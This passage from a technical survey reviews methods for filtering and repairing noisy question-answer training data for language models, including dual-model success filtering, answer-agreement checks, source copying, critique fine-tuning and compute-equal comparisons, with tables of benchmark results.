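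Which questions survive filtering also depends on the model that attempts them. *RLPR* (2025) cut Ma and colleagues' dataset from 231,833 questions to 77,687 by removing mathematics, school-level and history questions and keeping those that GPT-4.1-mini rated as needing the most reasoning. Its researchers found that filtering by success rate during training could remove over 90% of the questions for Llama and Gemma models, and they left that filter out for those models.

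#### Using a weak model and a strong one

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, used two models of different strength. They pooled 11.4 million questions from existing mathematics datasets, including *MegaScience*. Removing duplicates, questions that overlapped with tests, and unsuitable questions, such as those that referred to a missing figure or an unnamed theorem, left 3.3 million. They also dropped multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, because a model can easily match a wrong answer key by guessing.

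Qwen3-8B then attempted each question four times without long reasoning, and the team kept only the 815,300 that it never solved. A stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, made five attempts at each of these with long reasoning, and the team kept the 459,600 that it solved at least once. If the chance of matching the key is p for the weaker model and q for the stronger one, a question survives with probability

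(1 − p)⁴ × [1 − (1 − q)⁵].

This is much better at removing errors that both models share. If each model gives the same wrong answer as the economics key half the time, the question has a 6% chance of being kept, compared with 99% under Ma and colleagues' rule. But if only the stronger model makes the mistake (p near zero, q at 50%), the wrong key is kept 97% of the time.

The drawback is that the method discards every question the weaker model can solve even once. It also takes about 13 million short attempts and 4 million long ones, compared with at most 8 million attempts for Ma and colleagues. Training on 100,000 questions that Qwen3-8B tended to fail gave an average score of 44.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with 37.2% for a random 100,000. But a teacher model wrote new solutions for the final dataset, so the gain probably comes more from the questions' difficulty than from removing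 wrong answers.

### Filtering by agreement with the reference answer

For supervised fine-tuning, builders can have a model write a full solution and keep it only if it agrees with the reference answer. Yuan and colleagues tested this on NaturalReasoning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rejected 38% of its own responses, and they then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either all the responses or only those that were kept.

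| Training data | Examples | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.82% | 49.79% |
| All responses | 12,349 | 31.82% | 49.92% |
| Responses that agreed | 7,646 | 32.15% | 50.06% |

The filtered set's gain on GPQA-Diamond, from 31.82% to 32.15%, is too small to support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the reference answers are useful. GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions, so 31.82% is 63 correct answers. If Yuan and colleagues averaged three checkpoints here, as they normally do, 32.15% is two more correct answers out of 594. The standard error for a test of this size is about 3.3 points, ten times the difference.

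The experiment was also unlikely to detect a benefit, because training on the full set hardly changed the model. It shows at most that removing 38% of the responses did no visible harm and reduced the compute needed for training.

Two larger experiments gave conflicting results on whether such checks help. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, generated 63,200 solutions to mathematics questions with DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of them. When these were chosen at random, the model averaged 41.6% over eight tests of mathematics, code and science. When they were solutions that a GPT model had verified, it averaged 40.0%, and its score on the mathematics tests was 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for the random half. Training on all 63,200 gave an average of 41.9%. No answer filter clearly beat keeping everything in any of the three fields, so the team left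 this step out. Filtering the questions was more useful, and choosing those to which a model wrote the longest responses worked best for mathematics and science.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that checking solutions raised test scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 solutions, either unchecked or checked against the stored answers by a small grading model. The model averaged 77.0% on four mathematics tests when trained on checked solutions and 75.0% when trained on unchecked ones. Nearly all the difference came from competition problems. On olympiad questions it scored 66.0% with the check and 62.2% without, while on GSM8K it scored 91.8% and 91.7%.

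The number of solutions per question may explain the disagreement. Guha and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions to each question, so correct solutions could outweigh wrong ones. Gao and colleagues' final dataset has one solution per question. WebInstruct is closer to Gao and colleagues' dataset, which suggests that checking its answers would help, but neither team reports how many wrong solutions its check removed.

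Checking the final answer also does not show how the solution reached it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, all the training solutions had passed the same correctness check, but those written to justify a visible answer lowered the trained model's accuracy. The study recommends hiding the answer while the model writes its solution, then comparing the two answers.

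### Copying instead of rewriting

A model that copies its answers from the page has little opportunity to invent anything. In FineInstructions, Patel and colleagues require at least 80% of each answer to be excerpted from the source document. The model generates only a few words to mark where a long excerpt begins and ends, and a program pastes in the text between. This also saves money, as does the model's small size of 3 billion parameters.

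The other 20% can still contain mistakes. A 200-word answer can include 40 words of the model's own, enough to introduce the excerpt with a false claim. An accurate excerpt can also mislead if it omits a preceding sentence that limited the claim to certain conditions. The judge model mainly grades relevance, but it also removes some answers that the document doesn't support.

Requiring at least 80% of an answer to be copied from the source preserves any errors in the source and any damage from conversion. The rule also conflicts with one purpose of refinement, which is to add explanations. If a quiz page gives an eight-word answer, the model can add only two words, which isn't enough to explain anything. Copying therefore suits pages that already contain good explanations, but bare answers need another method. A rewriter trained to be faithful has more freedom to change the wording, but it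 also preserves errors in the source.

Patel and colleagues report that models trained from scratch on FineInstructions gave better responses than models trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary documents or of other synthetic data. FineInstructions also differs from the other data in its questions and filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

### Learning to criticise the answers

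Wang and colleagues left the wrong answers in the data but stopped training the model to imitate them. In critique fine-tuning, the model reads a question and its stored answer, and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. When tested, it just answers questions. The table shows averages on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 37.8 before fine-tuning. Every dataset had about 50,000 examples.

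| What the model learned to write | Average |
|---|---|
| WebInstruct's answers | 35.1 |
| WebInstruct's answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques of WebInstruct's answers | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct's answers, shorter examples only | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of WebInstruct's answers | 57.1 |

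Training on critiques beats training on GPT-4o's own answers by an average of 6.7 points across six tests. This lead doesn't depend on the two competitions with only 30 and 40 questions, since it is 7.1 points on the other four tests. But it is uneven, and 2.8 of the 6.7 points come from Minerva-Math, a set of university-level problems. On that test, training on critiques gave 42.3% and training on GPT-4o's answers gave 25.7%.

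Much of the improvement over the raw pairs comes from the stronger model, GPT-4o. Replacing WebInstruct's answers with GPT-4o's raised the average score by 15.3 points, and training on GPT-4o's critiques instead of its answers added another 6.7. By this measure, the answers alone account for about 70% of the total gain. The share is similar for DeepSeek-Math-7B and nearer 60% for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 48.6 with critiques and 36.8 with GPT-4o's answers.

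The training format matters too. Training on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave a slightly better result than training on GPT-4o's answers. Shorter examples kept most of this advantage, so length doesn't explain it. Critiques may work better because the model isn't learning a new way to present answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 14 points on GSM8K after learning to imitate the raw pairs, but less than one after learning to criticise them.

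Using the weaker critic lowered scores by 5.1 points, however, and Wang and colleagues didn't test a critic as weak as the model being trained. When they had models criticise and revise their own answers at test time, the results were worse than with direct answers, because the models missed real errors and marked correct solutions as wrong. Critique fine-tuning may therefore need a teacher that is more capable than the student.

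WebInstruct's mistakes don't seem essential, since critiques of the model's own answers worked nearly as well. The dataset mainly supplied varied questions. With critiques, it gave a higher average than MetaMathQA (53.3) or NuminaMath (53.2), although its raw pairs had done worse than either. Adding 50,000 ordinary solutions from AceMath to the critiques lowered the result to 54.8.

Training took one hour on eight H100 processors, or eight processor-hours, not including the generation of 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o. The model averaged 50.2% on five mathematics tests, close to the 50.9% of a model trained by reinforcement learning for 1,152 processor-hours. Judging by the sample that Wang and colleagues read, about a fifth of the critiques are probably inaccurate, and the model trained on those too. None of the tests measured whether training on inaccurate critiques made the model's explanations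 less truthful.

### Improving or rebuilding poor pairs

Filters tend to discard hard questions along with bad answers. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FiNE*, tried to keep the questions and fix the answers, using about 49,000 Chinese instructions with answers from GPT-4. A model scored each pair on whether the request was reasonable, how difficult it was, and whether the answer was accurate. Easy requests stayed in the dataset only if their answers were very accurate, but requests that were both reasonable and difficult stayed however poor their answers were.

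GPT-4 then wrote its own answer to each remaining request and compared it with the stored one, and the team kept whichever GPT-4 judged better. He and colleagues had noticed that a model misjudges some answers if it grades them without first working out its own. Finally, they generated new requests to restore variety. The final set had about 15,000 pairs.

| Data used to train Yi-1.5-9B | AlignBench (out of 10) | HalluQA (answers without hallucination) |
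|---|---|---|
| All original pairs | 4.12 | 46.0% |
| Random selection | 4.19 | 47.3% |
| Filtered | 4.40 | 47.1% |
| Filtered, better answer chosen | 4.51 | 52.0% |
| Filtered, better answer chosen, new requests added | 4.85 | 53.6% |

AlignBench measures general helpfulness in Chinese, and HalluQA has 450 questions designed to provoke false answers. On HalluQA, the filter did no better than random selection, but choosing better answers raised the score by about 5 percentage points, or 22 questions. Using GPT-4's answers throughout gave a score of 50.4%, so a few of the original answers may have been worth keeping.

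The same version of GPT-4 improved the data and graded the tests, so its grades may have favoured its own style. When it rated two answers equally good, the team kept the one with more lines, which rewards padding. The method would probably catch the false claim about "gypped" in WebInstruct, but it would miss any error on the page that GPT-4 also makes.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, built new pairs out of poor ones. They had GPT-4o-mini rate about 300,000 examples from five instruction datasets for rarity, complexity and informativeness. They then chose representative examples from 123,786 low-scoring pairs and had the model combine them into new questions and answers. The model checked whether each new pair was complete, clear and consistent. Fixed rules turned each failure into a specific repair instruction,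 and the model could try again up to twice at each of two stages, so a single candidate can require around ten model calls.

This produced 54,888 pairs. After training on them, Mistral-7B averaged 52.2% on five tests, compared with 45.7% after training on the low-scoring originals and 48.7% after training on all 300,000 examples. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 57.4%, 51.8% and 56.8%. Combining pairs without the checks and repairs gave only 45.6% for Mistral and 51.9% for Llama, so those steps were responsible for most of the gain over the originals. About two-thirds of Llama's average gain came from an 18.9-point rise on TyDiQA, which involves answering questions about passages in many languages. Its GSM8K score didn't improve.

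Yang and colleagues also compared 30 of the rebuilt pairs with their sources. They found 28 questions clear but only 18 answers faithful and consistent, and 14 pairs met all five criteria. The Wilson interval for the share of faithful answers is 42% to 75%. A dataset can therefore raise benchmark scores even when a large minority of its answers depart from their sources.

The method has a more basic limitation for WebInstruct, whose largest subject is mathematics. Before rebuilding anything, Yang and colleagues removed code, tables and formulas whose meaning depends on their layout. Conversion damages these parts of a web page most.

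### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these studies compare datasets of equal size and leave out what it cost to make them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included that cost. They estimate the total computation for training on a partly rewritten collection of web text as

6ND + 4N_rRD,

where N is the number of parameters in the trained model, D the number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens that a model has rewritten, and N_r the number of parameters in the rewriter. The second term covers reading the original and writing the new version, on the assumption that they are equally long.

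By this formula, refining a token with Qwen-72B takes about seven times as much computation as training Mistral-7B on it once (4 × 72 = 288, against 6 × 7 = 42). Refinement therefore probably took more computation than training a single model of that size. However, many models can train on WebInstruct once it is refined, which lowers the refinement computation per model.

Roberts and colleagues used a rewriter with only 1.7 billion parameters. With a small budget, models predicted general web text best when less than 10% of their training text was rewritten. The best share rose to 32% at the largest budget, which was enough to train a model with 22 billion parameters, and rewriting then added less than 2% to the cost. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%, probably because the rewriter had learned from better material on these subjects than the web pages contained.

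Yu and Xiong compared how much H100 time different methods need to rewrite 72 billion tokens. Their 1-billion-parameter rewriter took 727 hours, including 29 for its own training. Their 4-billion-parameter version took 1,728 hours, and the most compute-intensive method took 63,360. They also trained a model without rewritten data, using the same total compute by training it longer on original pages. The model trained with the smaller rewriter's output still did better in all five categories of tests.

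Using a small model to rewrite pretraining data can therefore be worth the compute. Both teams worked with whole documents, and neither measured wrong answers in its comparison. Solving the problem is often the part of repairing a question-answer pair that takes the most compute, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not be able to do it. None of the experiments above compares different repairs of mined pairs using equal compute.

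The table below matches the main defects with the most suitable methods, based partly on these experiments and partly on how the methods work.

| Defect | Most suitable method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or condition lost before refinement | Return to the page and convert it again | New crawl and extraction | Pages that have disappeared or hide their answers |
| Question that needs a missing figure | Model check for completeness | One short response per question | Gaps that leave a sensible question |
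| Answer from a neighbouring exercise | Repeated attempts, dropping questions that all fail | Several solutions per question | Chance matches; also discards valid hard questions |
| Wrong answer on the page | New solution written without seeing the answer, then compared | One or more long solutions per question | Errors that the solver shares |
| Answer without reasoning | New solution written without seeing the answer | One long solution per question | Questions that the solver can't answer |
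| Facts invented in refinement | Copying from the source | Little, as the model writes few words | Source errors; adds almost no explanation |
| False explanation of a stored answer | Critique by a stronger model | One long critique per pair | Mistakes in the critiques themselves |
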